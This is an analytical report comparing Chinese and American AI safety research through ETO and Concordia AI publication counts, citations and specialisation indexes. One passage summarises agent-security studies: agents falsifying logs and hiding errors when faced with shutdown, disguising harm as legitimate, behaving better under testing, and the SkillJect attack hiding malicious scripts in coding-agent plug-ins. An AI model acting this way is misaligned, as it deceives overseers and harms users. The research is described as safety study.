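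ETO may also have changed its sources. It credits Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and conference papers, in *CAT*, a related tool for tracking countries' AI activity, but the current documentation for the Merged Academic Corpus does not list it. Either the credit is out of date or ETO stopped using Web of Science. Because Web of Science records authors' addresses fairly consistently, losing it could leave more articles without a country.

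New material in OpenAlex is a less likely cause. OpenAlex's *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing* says that Walden added 190 million works, many times the number of AI papers ETO counts. But ETO says its corpus has over 280 million articles, compared with the figure of over 260 million in its *Country AI Activity Metrics*. Unless the documentation is out of date, most of those 190 million works have not entered the corpus.

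The language filter may also have changed. ETO's post on the 2018–2023 edition refers to articles with English titles "and" abstracts, while its documentation requires only one or the other. This is probably just loose wording. If the difference is real, the current edition includes articles without abstracts that the previous one left out, and such incomplete records are also likely to lack affiliations.

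A change in the safety classifier is the least convincing explanation. ETO's list of major changes to its corpus includes new data sources, a new program for matching organisations and a new set of research fields in October 2025, but not retraining the classifier. A new classifier could change the worldwide total, but it would have to treat American and Chinese papers very differently to halve the American share and leave China's unchanged.

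### The missing American articles

The American total fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 between editions, which is the clearest sign of a change in the data. Both editions cover 2019 to 2023, but the later one drops 2018 and adds 2024. Because American output was growing, this should have raised the total. If output grew steadily at the rate in the current edition, there would be about 1,400 American articles in 2018 and 2,500 in 2024, so the new total should have been around 14,600. The actual figure is nearly a fifth lower.

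The same calculation for China gives about 7,200 articles. The actual figure, 6,772, is 6% lower, and rounding in the older percentages could explain most of the gap. ETO's revisions therefore seem to have removed many more articles from the American count than from the Chinese one.

Some of the removals may be corrections. ETO says the current edition uses "more accurate author-affiliation metadata", and a better program for matching organisations could have removed articles that had been wrongly credited to the United States. If so, the American share was never as high as 40%.

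Alternatively, ETO may no longer have affiliation data for some American articles, in which case the current American total is too low. The totals would look the same under either explanation, and ETO has not published a comparison of the old and new data for the same years.

*Project Results From COMET* (Price, 2026) reports that the COMET team trained a small language model to extract affiliations from arXiv papers and produced the first open dataset of affiliations covering all of arXiv, up to December 2025. This dataset could help show how many of the safety papers with no country in other databases are American and how many are Chinese.

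### The ratio of Chinese to American papers

A direct comparison between the two countries avoids the worldwide total altogether. If C is the number of Chinese articles, A the number of American articles and T the worldwide total, then:

(C ÷ T) ÷ (A ÷ T) = C ÷ A

The ratio of Chinese to American articles does not depend on the world total, T, so articles from smaller countries or with no country do not affect it directly. There were about 0.30 Chinese articles for every American one in the first edition, 0.40 in the second and 0.57 in the third. China has been catching up with the United States even though its share of the world total has not changed.

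The ratio still changes when ETO gets better or worse at identifying one country's articles. The estimates above of 7,200 Chinese and 14,600 American articles would give a ratio of 0.49 instead of 0.57. By those estimates, about half of the latest rise came from the growth of Chinese research and half from changes in ETO's data.

The direction of the trend is much more certain. The whole increase from 0.30 to 0.57 would be false only if ETO's ability to identify American articles, relative to Chinese ones, had fallen by nearly half since the first edition. The current edition alone also shows the same trend. Chinese output in 2024 was 4.65 times its 2019 level and American output was 1.66 times its 2019 level, so the ratio of Chinese to American output rose by a factor of 2.8 in five years.

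The ratio of Chinese to American safety articles is also higher for a single recent year than for the full six years. If output in both countries grew steadily, China published about 460 articles in 2019 and 2,130 in 2024, while the United States published about 1,510 and 2,500. The ratio would then be about 0.30 in 2019 and 0.85 in 2024. The six-year figure of 0.57 combines years when China published little with years when it was close to the American level.

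A smaller uncertainty is whether China's total includes Hong Kong. ETO uses "country" for any place with its own code in an international standard, and Hong Kong has one, so its articles may be counted separately. If they are, Hong Kong has no more articles than Japan's 931, since it is not among the ten listed countries. Adding its articles to China's total would therefore raise the ratio to 0.65 at most.

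Delays in the data matter less. ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. If growth was steady, 2023 and 2024 supplied about 55% of China's articles and 40% of America's. If a tenth of both countries' articles from those years were missing, China's total would be about 5% too low and America's about 4%, which would barely change the ratio.

The ratio also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so ETO advises against using the Almanac to draw definitive conclusions about China's overall research output. The classifier's error rate for each country is unknown, and its errors could make the ratio too high or too low.

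### Growth rates and crossing dates

India's growth of 1,481% is by far the highest in the table, but it started from very few articles. With steady growth, its output rose from about 65 in 2019 to a little over 1,000 in 2024. The United States also added about 1,000 articles over those years, an increase of only 66%, while China added nearly 1,700.

A small starting figure also makes the growth rate very sensitive to mistakes. If ETO had missed 30 Indian articles from 2019, the correct growth rate would be about 980% instead of 1,481%. Correcting the same mistake for the United States would lower its rate only from 66% to 63%. In another dataset, which counts the safety articles written jointly by researchers from each pair of countries, ETO leaves out any pair with fewer than 25 joint articles in a year, because errors in linking authors to countries make such small numbers unreliable.

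China's growth rate is more meaningful than India's because China started with more articles, about 460. But growth usually slows as a field gets bigger. Growing by 36% a year required about 170 more articles in 2020 than the year before, and would have required an increase of almost 800 in 2025.

Extending the Chinese and American figures is therefore not a safe way to predict when China will overtake the United States. If each country's annual output kept growing by a constant percentage, China would have passed the United States in 2025. But the same six-year totals and growth rates also fit annual output that rises by a fixed number of articles in each country. In that case, China published about 1,860 articles in 2024 and the United States 2,460, and China would not move ahead until 2031.

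Neither pattern is likely to be exactly right. Growth has not been smooth, as ETO reported an especially large jump in worldwide safety research in 2023. The latest data revisions also seem to have removed roughly as many American articles as the United States published in all of 2024, and another change of that size could move the date of a predicted crossing by years.

ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives AI publication figures for each year and marks the years that ETO considers incomplete, so it is better for tracking trends than six-year totals. Even if yearly figures confirmed that China had overtaken another country, they would show only that Chinese institutions took part in more English-language safety papers. ETO warns against using its counts alone to decide which country is ahead in a technology.

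### Safety research as a share of all AI research

In the first two editions, ETO estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide. Semafor, which first reported the figure, took it as a sign that people talked about AI safety more than they studied it, but noted that 30,000 papers was a substantial number for such a new technology. Safety research was growing quickly in both editions, but ETO explained that safety's share remained small because AI research as a whole was growing too.

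ETO's announcement of the current edition does not give a new percentage for safety's share of AI articles, but it can be calculated from the tables. ETO credits China with 459,932 AI articles from 2019 to 2024, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.85 million AI articles worldwide. The 56,000 safety articles are about 3% of these.

The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks, since 2.4% rounds to 2% and 2.6% rounds to 3%. ETO's revisions may also have reduced its count of AI articles. For 45,000 safety articles to round to 2% of AI research in the 2018–2023 edition, there must have been at least 1.8 million AI articles. The current total is only slightly higher, although it replaces 2018 with 2024, when researchers published far more about AI than in 2018. Safety has probably become a larger part of the field, but ETO's editions are not consistent enough to show by how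 much.

Safety's three per cent share is still small compared with some other subjects. Over the same six years, ETO counted nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and more than 130,000 on large language models. Safety has far more articles than autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and has roughly 23,000. These subjects overlap, so a paper on stopping a language model from giving dangerous medical advice could count under medicine, language models and safety.

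## Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers

Concordia AI counts a much smaller body of work than ETO does, and its staff choose the papers themselves. The count grew out of a series of reports for foreign readers that began in October 2023. Concordia AI wrote in the first report that people abroad still had a limited understanding of China's views and actions on AI safety and that it wanted to close this gap, according to the forum post *new report on the state of ai safety in china* (2023). Its list of papers starts in April 2023.

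### How a paper gets onto the list

Concordia AI collects both preprints and published papers, so a study can count even if no conference has accepted it. The study must deal with safety and use a large model or an AI model for scientific research. The invented face-recognition study from Tsinghua and Stanford might qualify if its authors asked the same question about a large chatbot. Concordia AI noted in 2024 that Chinese evaluations were focusing more on dangers such as chemical misuse, "rather than just toxicity, bias, and content security", which suggests it had counted some studies of bias in large models.

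The study must also have a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". The 2024 report does not define this phrase, but refers readers to a guide in the database for the full method. One workable test would be whether someone who guided the research works at a Chinese institution. Concordia AI already records the last two or three authors of each paper for another purpose, but the report does not present this as its test. The vagueness has little effect on the trend if staff interpret the phrase the same way each year.

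Concordia AI then sorts the papers into six research directions, which it adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who has published several classifications of AI safety problems.

| Direction | What it covers | An example from the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling a model's tendencies and making its actions benefit society | A Tianjin University preprint on whether value alignment can be controlled across languages |
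| Robustness | Withstanding outside interference | A study by Tsinghua and the company RealAI of image attacks on the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse and faked images | Fudan University's work on watermarks for language models |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting dangerous new abilities | SALAD-Bench, a Shanghai AI Laboratory test with questions on biological harm, malware and manipulation |
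| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | A Peking University study that decoded beliefs from a language model's internal activity |
| Monitoring: other | Hidden triggers, known as trojans, and calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | None described |

The boundaries between these directions are loose. The paper on backdoor attacks by Peking University and WeChat AI appears under robustness instead of "other monitoring", although "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. FLAMES, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's benchmark of harmlessness and Chinese values, appears under evaluations, although it tests a model's values more than its dangerous abilities. Another team could sort the same papers into a different mix of topics without changing the total.

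### Growth from 2023 to 2026

Concordia AI's May 2024 report gave an average of 6 papers a month for the first seven months of the list, roughly April to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month for the next six. Concordia AI's review of 2024 divides the same database by calendar year and gives about 7 a month for 2023 and 18 a month for 2024, with data up to mid-December.

The two sets of averages overlap, so combining them shows roughly when the increase happened. An average of 6 papers a month from April to October 2023 gives 42 papers, and an average of 7 a month from April to December gives 63. That leaves about 21 papers for November and December, or 10 a month. The six months from November 2023 to April 2024 averaged nearly 15 papers a month, or about 90 in total, so about 69 date from January to April 2024, or 17 a month. These figures are rough because the averages are rounded, but they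 suggest that output rose steeply around the end of 2023 and then stayed almost level for the rest of 2024.

Concordia AI also noticed that the rate was flat. It suggested that interest might have stopped growing after rising sharply in the two years after ChatGPT's release, but said research could accelerate again if agents, robots or AI for science attracted more attention.

Output accelerated in 2025. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, mentions that the database had collected over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. About 280 of those should date from 2023 and 2024. That leaves at least 420 for the first eleven months of 2025, or about 38 a month, which is twice the 2024 rate.

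This calculation assumes that Concordia AI did not add many older papers to its count. If it had added 60, the average for 2025 would fall to about 33 a month. The rate would have stayed at 18 only if it had added more than 200, nearly doubling its earlier total for 2023 and 2024. Most of the rise is therefore probably real.

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July 2026, together with an interactive website. Labenz used the website for his figure of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. The table lists the figures.

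| Period | Papers a month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| April–October 2023 | 6 | Concordia AI's average |
| April–December 2023 | about 7 | Concordia AI's average |
| November 2023–April 2024 | nearly 15 | Concordia AI's average |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI's average |
| January–November 2025 | about 38 | Calculated from the running total |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 | Labenz's reading of the website |

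The last two rows are less reliable than the others. The Cognitive Revolution describes the increase since 2023 as more than tenfold, because Labenz put the starting point at "a couple" of papers a month. Using Concordia AI's own average of 7, the increase is about eightfold. Labenz may have been looking at the first months on the chart, when there were fewer papers than the yearly average. Any change in the inclusion rules between editions would also affect the comparison.

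Part of the growth may come from how Concordia AI defines a frontier model. In 2024 it drew the line between GPT-3 and the newer GPT-3.5. If the line is still at about that level, it excludes fewer papers every year, because newer models are more capable at the same size. A university group with a few graphics processors might have studied a model below the line in early 2023. Two years later, the group could download a model above the line and study the same question on the same equipment. Its papers would then start to count, and Concordia AI's total would rise without any increase in safety research.

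Nobody has measured how large this effect is. A compiler could estimate it by sampling Chinese language-model safety papers from 2023, including those that Concordia AI left out, and counting how many were excluded only because of the model they used. If half the sample were excluded for that reason, research on language-model safety would have grown much more slowly than the database suggests.

### What the papers are about

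Alignment was the most common direction in the spring of 2024. In much of the earlier work, Chinese researchers had tried to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. By 2024 several groups had moved on to unlearning. Microsoft Research Asia tried to improve Constitutional AI, an approach in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Its researchers built a library of safety guidelines and combined the guidelines with the user's input.

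Other groups studied how to align agents that act in the world or work together. Researchers at Fudan University used an evolutionary approach to make agents follow social norms. A Tsinghua institute argued that an agent must simultaneously fit its user's intentions, how its surroundings change, and limits on its own time and spending. An agent that books a cheap flight but takes six hours and runs up a large computing bill would meet only the first requirement.

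Research on robustness included a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that rewrites requests in ordinary language as computer code. If a model refuses a harmful request in English but complies when the same request is written as code, its safety training has not carried over to the new form. A Tsinghua group attacked multi-agent systems, using a simulated team to produce threats at different levels and in different roles.

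Few papers in Concordia AI's database were about interpretability. Concordia AI explains this partly by noting that much interpretability research uses models smaller than the ones it counts. Researchers often choose small models for this work because they have fewer parts to examine. The low share is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers neglect the subject. However, Toner and Acharya did not exclude small models, and they also found China further behind the United States in interpretability than in robustness. Their data are older, but they suggest that the exclusion of small models is not the whole explanation.

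Alignment and robustness still had the most papers in 2024, while interpretability grew in number of papers and as a share of the total. Researchers looked inside language models for the layers, neurons and attention heads (components that determine which parts of a text influence one another) that affect whether a model behaves safely. Some of this growth may be due to better small models. An interpretability researcher who replaced an old model with a newer one of the same size could have brought their work within Concordia AI's scope.

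Agents were another growing subject. Concordia AI found 17 papers from 2024 with "agent" in the title, about 8% of the year's total. The full number may be higher, since a paper can be about agents without using the word in its title. Other papers dealt with malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards. Some used unlearning as a defence against jailbreaks, and these could be classified under either alignment or robustness.

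By the spring of 2026, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* described "a flood" of papers on the security of agents. In one of them, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The researchers identified two triggers. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when faced with shutdown, and others bent the rules to serve the person or organisation they worked for. Better reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour but changed it from strategic deception to openly breaking the rules and justifying it.

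A Fudan University team built a system that automatically creates test environments for agents. Ordinary code runs the files, databases and tools, which have to stay consistent, while a language model writes the dialogue and other changeable details. In these tests, weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, and stronger ones by disguising their actions as legitimate. Another paper tested SkillJect, an attack that uses the plug-in packages of coding agents. The attack hides malicious code in helper scripts and puts innocent-looking instructions in the documentation to make the agent run those scripts. It succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a cruder version.

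These papers show what Chinese groups were working on, but the newsletter's editors chose them because agents were in the news. The five papers they describe in detail are all about agents. The seven others on their list don't have "agent" in their titles, and include two on keeping a model safe after fine-tuning and one on the safety of language models in science.

Labenz also chose examples to show how closely Chinese work resembles Western work, including studies of deception, of models that behave better when they detect a test, and of attacks on models that control robots. He thought interpretability was rising, citing two papers from March 2026. That agrees with the trend Concordia AI reported for 2024, but two papers are too few to measure how large interpretability's share has become.

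### Counting research groups

Concordia AI also counts "key" research groups. It calls the last two or three authors listed on a paper its anchor authors, and assumes they probably guided the work. A group counts as key if at least one of its researchers is an anchor author on three or more frontier safety papers.

The assumption fits the usual order of names in machine learning but works less well for short author lists. On a paper with three authors, all three can be anchor authors, including the doctoral student who did most of the work. The rule also favours groups in which one professor supervises everything. A laboratory with three safety papers under one professor would qualify, but one with ten papers would not if five professors had each supervised two.

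The first report, in October 2023, listed 13 groups. The May 2024 report listed 11, even though the number of papers had risen sharply, because Concordia AI had introduced the three-paper requirement, which it called "a much higher bar". It removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023 and merged two Tsinghua groups because Professor Huang Minlie led the relevant research at both. It added ByteDance's Responsible AI team, a computer vision laboratory at Peking University, the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Tsinghua's language-processing laboratory.

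By December 2024 the list had grown to 24 groups. Concordia AI noted that the monthly number of papers had held steady over the same period, and suggested that more Chinese researchers might be focusing mainly on frontier safety.

A simpler explanation is that groups had more time to reach three papers. The database covered about 13 months in May 2024 and more than 20 in December. A professor who guided a safety paper every six months would have had two by May and at least three by December. The May report described the requirement as three papers over the past year, but the December description gives no time limit, so the December list seems to draw on the whole period.

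The size of the database supports this explanation. It held about 130 papers in the spring of 2024 and about 270 in December. The list of key groups grew at almost the same pace, from one group for roughly every 12 papers to one for every 11. Concordia AI observed that the monthly rate of papers held steady, but the rule for listing a group depends on its accumulated number of papers. Counting the groups that reached three papers in each separate twelve-month period would remove the problem, and anyone could do this from the published list of papers.

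Concordia AI also used the groups to judge quality. It looked for anchor authors who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at one of nine leading conferences, or who were among the top 2% of scientists in their field in a ranking by Stanford researchers. Eight of the 11 groups in May 2024 had at least one such author. Six groups had an author with an award or nomination and seven had one in the ranking, so five groups met both standards.

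From this, Concordia AI concluded that the groups were likely to produce high-quality safety research, but acknowledged that both measures are "incomplete and lagging". The ranking used citations up to the end of 2022, before the database begins, so no citation of a paper in the database could have affected it. A scientist could have earned a place for work on image recognition or machine translation. The honours show that established researchers had taken up frontier safety, but they are poor evidence of the safety papers' quality. Concordia AI encouraged people to read the papers and judge for themselves.

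### Why ETO's count is ten times larger

At 18 papers a month, Concordia AI's total for 2024 is about 216. The estimate of 2,130 Chinese articles in ETO's data for that year is almost ten times as high. The lower estimate of 1,860, which assumes that output rose by the same number of articles each year, is nearly nine times as high.

Errors by ETO's classifier cannot explain much of the difference between the two counts. Correcting for the classifier's measured precision and recall would reduce ETO's count from 2,130 articles to about 1,960, still nine times Concordia AI's total. Most of the difference must therefore come from ETO's broader definition of safety.

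Concordia AI must also miss some papers that fit its definition, but it has not published an estimate of how many. If it found only half of the papers that fit, there would have been about 430 Chinese frontier safety papers in 2024, and ETO's count would be about five times that number.

The two sets partly overlap. If ETO's classifier recognised four fifths of Concordia AI's papers, in line with its measured recall, those four fifths would make up about 8% of ETO's Chinese safety articles for 2024. Some of Concordia AI's papers, such as the study that used language models to detect faked images, may not meet ETO's definition, because ETO excludes work that uses AI against outside dangers.

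The tenfold gap applies only to 2024. A similar estimate for 2023 puts ETO's count at about 1,570 Chinese articles, or 130 a month, nearly twenty times Concordia AI's 7. For 2025, extending ETO's Chinese growth by either method gives between 180 and 240 articles a month, five or six times Concordia AI's 38. These projections are rough, but they make it clear enough that research on large models has become a bigger part of Chinese safety research, partly because researchers in every branch of AI have switched to them. A group that tested the robustness of image classifiers in 2020 may now test chatbots, which leaves ETO's count unchanged but adds to Concordia AI's.

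### The compiler's interests and the missing American count

Concordia AI has reasons to want Chinese safety research to look healthy, because it has working relationships with people whose research it counts. In 2026 it joined the AI safety working group of TC260, the Chinese standards committee. According to ChinaTalk, the group's chairman is Zhou Bowen, who also runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the largest contributors to the database.

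There is little sign that this has inflated the figures. Concordia AI shortened its own list of groups when it introduced the three-paper rule, though it could easily have defended a longer one. It reported that interpretability was weak, and at the end of 2024 it suggested, too pessimistically, that interest had levelled off. Readers can also remove doubtful papers from the published list and recount. Rejecting a quarter of the 2024 papers as watermarking, content security or ordinary work on chatbots would leave about 160, still well above the 2023 rate.

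Omissions are harder for a reader to check. Concordia AI says that excluding small models leaves out many safety-relevant papers, and this probably distorts the picture of university research most. A university group may choose a small model because it cannot afford a large one, or because it wants to study a mechanism in detail before looking for it in other models. The count leaves out such a paper even if it matters a great deal for the safety of frontier models. The exclusion would distort a comparison between countries less if a compiler applied it equally to all of them.

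Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers, and no other organisation has published a count of American papers under the same rules. Labenz got his estimate for the United States and other English-speaking countries by asking Claude and a second chatbot. Both replies included the caveat that the answer depended on what he wanted to count.

Researchers could compare the two countries properly by applying Concordia AI's rules to American institutions for a single year. They would need to search as thoroughly as Concordia AI does in China and use the same test for a substantial contribution. They would also have to decide whether to include research that American companies publish only on their own websites, since Concordia AI's rules cover only preprints and papers.

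## Comparing countries by more than totals: specialisation, citations and subject mix

ETO's data show how many safety papers each country publishes, how much of its AI research is about safety, and how often other researchers cite it.

### The specialisation index

The specialisation index compares a country's output on safety with its output in AI as a whole:

specialisation index = country's share of the world's safety papers ÷ country's share of the world's AI papers

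An index of 1 means that safety makes up the same share of a country's AI research as it does worldwide. For 2019 to 2024, ETO credits China with 12% of safety articles and 25% of all AI articles, which gives an index of 0.48. The American shares are 21% and 14%, which give an index of 1.5.

The same comparison is easier to understand as a percentage of each country's own research. The table uses article counts from ETO's pages on safety and on AI as a whole. The last two columns are calculated from these counts, with a world average of about 3%.

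| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles | Specialisation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.1 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

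China's index is low but not unusual. India's is lower and Japan's is about the same, although the three countries have very different governments and AI industries. An explanation based only on Chinese politics would not account for the low values in India and Japan.

Safety articles seem to lack a recorded country more often than other AI articles, which lowers every country's index. Comparing two countries' indexes removes this problem if the missing articles are spread evenly between them. China's index is now about a third of the American one. It was a little over a fifth in ETO's first edition, which covered 2017 to 2022. China then had 12% of safety articles and 25% of AI articles, the same shares as now, while the US had 40% and 18%. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a similar gap in ETO's data for 2017 to 2021, when safety made up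 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones.

The gap has therefore narrowed, and growth rates within the current edition support this. If output grew steadily, safety's share of AI articles rose from about 0.9% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024 in China, and from 4% to 5% in the United States. China's share roughly doubled in those five years but is still much smaller than the American one.

Both shares in the index have to use the same database, years and counting rule. Dividing ETO's 12% by Hung's 36% for China's share of AI publications in 2025 would give an index of 0.33. That would make China look even less interested in safety, but only because the two shares aren't comparable.

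### What a low index does and does not show

A country can have a low index because its researchers avoid safety, or because it does a lot of AI research in fields where safety papers are rare. To illustrate the second case, suppose that in both China and the United States, safety makes up 6% of papers on language models and general machine-learning methods, but only 1% of papers that apply AI to factories, farms and hospitals. If 80% of Chinese papers and 40% of American papers are of the applied kind, safety will make up 2% of Chinese AI research and 4% of American AI research. China's index will then be half that of the United States, even though safety's share of papers within each field is the same in both countries.

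This is probably part of the explanation for China, whose researchers lean towards robotics and computer vision. By ETO's count, computer vision alone made up 32% of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022. Much of this work uses established methods to find faults in products or objects in satellite photographs, so the researchers have little occasion to study how their systems might cause harm.

But the example assumes a very large difference in subject mix and still produces only a twofold gap, while the real gap is threefold. Computer vision is also a poor example of a field without safety research, because much of the work on attacks that fool image classifiers comes from it, and ETO counts such work as safety. A large vision sector could raise a country's safety total. Calculating the share of safety papers separately for vision, language and robotics in each country would show how much the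 mix matters.

The index also depends on how much AI research a country publishes on topics other than safety. If Chinese institutions had published half as many AI articles but the same number on safety, China's index would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.85. China publishes more than twice as many safety articles as Germany, but Germany's index is more than twice China's.

Including articles that appear only in Chinese could raise or lower the index, because CNKI holds a great deal of both legal and policy work on 人工智能安全, which would raise it, and applied engineering papers, which would lower it. The index does show that safety has made up a smaller share of Chinese institutions' English-language AI research than of American institutions'. It can't show whether the reason is lack of concern, lack of money or the kinds of AI that each country studies.

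### Mean citations and top-cited papers

ETO reports two citation measures that seem to conflict. The average American safety article has over a third more citations than the average Chinese one, but almost the same proportion of each country's articles are among the most cited tenth for their year of publication.

| 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
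| Mean citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Top-cited articles | 1,643 | 916 |
| Top-cited articles as a share of the country's total | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Mean citations per top-cited article | 235.3 | 171.8 |
| Mean citations per other article (calculated) | 17.9 | 14.2 |

About three quarters of the difference in mean citations between the two countries comes from the top-cited articles. These are about equally common in both countries, but the American ones have far more citations each. If the American ones had averaged 171.8 citations, as the Chinese ones did, the American mean would have been about 39 instead of 48, not far above China's.

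A handful of papers could produce this effect. The 1,643 American articles have about 104,000 more citations than they would have at the Chinese average, and ten papers with 10,000 citations each would account for nearly all of them. ETO does not show how citations are spread within the top tenth, but they are very uneven in related research. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI and found a mean of 93.5 citations but a median of only 9.

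The mean is therefore a poor guide to a typical paper. It does show that the United States has produced more of the papers that a large part of the field cites, which matters for tracing where influential ideas come from. The top-cited rate instead measures how likely a country's papers are to be highly cited. China would need only about 25 more top-cited articles to match the American rate.

In ETO's earlier editions, Chinese safety papers were already about as likely as American ones to be highly cited. From 2017 to 2022, China had 12% of all safety articles and 20% of top-cited ones, which implies that about 17% of its articles were top-cited. The American rate was between 14% and 15%. In the next edition, both countries' rates work out to about 15%. So the American lead in highly cited safety papers, about 29% of the world's total against China's 16% in the current data, comes almost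 entirely from publishing more papers.

In AI as a whole, the pattern is reversed. ETO attributes 33% of top-cited articles to China and 24% to the United States. American articles are more likely to be top-cited (16.4%, against 13.0% for Chinese ones), but China has more top-cited articles because it publishes so many more overall. Hung also finds that China has recently led in high-impact AI papers. The United States still has more highly cited papers in safety, although it has lost that lead in AI overall.

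Under full counting, joint papers with American universities may inflate China's top-cited rate. In Shrestha and colleagues' data, 13 of the 60 papers with Chinese authors also had American ones. If a fifth of China's safety articles had American co-authors and a quarter of those were top-cited, excluding them would lower China's rate to 10.6% and the American rate to 12.4%. The nearly equal figures could therefore conceal a modest American advantage, and ETO would need to report joint papers separately to rule it out.

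### What else affects citations

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and Chinese safety papers are younger on average because China's output has grown much faster. Assuming steady growth in both countries, the average American article is a little over half a year older than the average Chinese one. If articles gained citations at a constant rate until August 2026, when ETO last updated the data, age alone would give American articles about 15% more citations on average. That is roughly two fifths of the gap in means. This age effect overlaps with the effect of a few famous papers, since the most famous papers are likely to be older.

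Comparing each article only with others from the same year, as ETO does to find the top-cited ones, removes most of the advantage that older articles have. It doesn't correct for differences between kinds of paper. Researchers cite a survey to avoid listing dozens of separate studies, and they cite a benchmark whenever they test a model on it. A benchmark with 500 citations has clearly been useful, but a paper that fixed the weakness the benchmark measures might have 50. Chinese and American groups have both produced many safety benchmarks, so it isn't obvious which country gains from these differences.

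Citation counts also vary by subject. Among the AI bias papers, those on fairness in general had a median of 13 citations, compared with 6 for language models and 3 for recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. Shrestha and colleagues found that Chinese researchers were concentrated in language models and recommender systems. A Chinese paper with 6 citations could therefore be typical of its subject but look weak compared with the average for the whole collection.

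Citations also don't closely follow a country's size or reputation. The United States had by far the most papers in that collection, but its median was 13 citations, behind Canada at 21, Austria at 19, Spain at 17 and the United Kingdom at 14.

### Do Chinese scientists cite one another too much?

A more serious objection is that researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more than its quality would justify, and that this home bias may be especially strong in China. If so, domestic citations would inflate China's citation figures. Nobody seems to have measured this bias for AI safety, so the evidence comes from science in general.

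Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied 3.75 million articles that appeared in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021, together with the roughly 202 million citations to them. They defined home bias as a subtraction:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − country's share of the world's papers

A country's home bias is the share of its citations that come from its own papers, minus its share of the world's papers. It would be zero if citations depended only on how much each country published. Chinese papers got 57.2% of their citations from China, which published about 15% of the world's papers, so China's home bias was 42.3 percentage points. American papers got 37.1% of their citations from the United States, which gave it a home bias of 15.9 points. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 scientific fields, and distance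 and language did not explain it.

Qiu and colleagues then reduced each country's home citations to the level expected for its size. China fell from second to fourth place in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and its average per paper fell from 39.7 to 23.0. If safety papers followed the same pattern, a similar correction would reduce ETO's Chinese mean from 35.5 to about 20 and the American mean from 48.1 to about 40. The American mean would then be roughly double the Chinese mean, instead of about a third higher.

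Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, dispute that picture. They built a network of more than 44 million publications and 1.8 billion citations, then shuffled the citations at random to estimate how many domestic citations each country would get by chance. The shuffle preserved publication years and the number of references and citations each paper had. Chinese papers got more domestic citations than expected by chance, but the ratio of actual to expected citations was comparatively low among the five large countries studied, and it had been falling.

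Qiu and colleagues disagree with Deng and colleagues partly because they subtract the expected share, while Deng and colleagues divide by it. In Qiu and colleagues' figures, China's home share is about 3.8 times what its size would predict, India's is more than 7 times and the United States' is 1.7 times. Dividing instead of subtracting therefore moves China from an extreme position to a middle one, though still above the United States.

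The two studies also set the expected share differently. China published about 15% of the world's papers over the whole period, but its share was much higher by the end, and recent papers are most likely to cite recent Chinese work. Deng and colleagues allow for this by keeping the years fixed when they shuffle. This difference in method probably isn't the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues also found an unusually large Chinese bias after controlling for changes over time within each field.

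Even a correct measure of home bias would not show why it occurs. Deng and colleagues point out that a country leading a field has good reason to cite its own papers. However, Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to link papers on the same topic. This suggests that some are courtesies or favours. As for the trend, *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) found that Chinese science's preference for its own work jumped after 2010, about when Deng and colleagues say it was weakening.

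The bias can also lie with foreign readers. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* found that Chinese researchers tend to cite American work, while Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. In chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) found that Chinese articles got half as many American citations as articles from other countries. The shortfall was 28% after careful controls for quality, and only Chinese scientists with unusually deep networks in the United States could partly overcome it.

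If American researchers overlook Chinese papers, this affects the correction for home bias. Suppose a Chinese paper gets 40 citations from China, 30 from the United States and 30 from elsewhere, so 40% come from home. If American researchers overlooked it half the time, it would get only 15 citations from the United States, and the home share would rise to 47% with the same number of Chinese citations. The paper would already have lost 15 citations, and discounting its Chinese citations would penalise it again for being overlooked.

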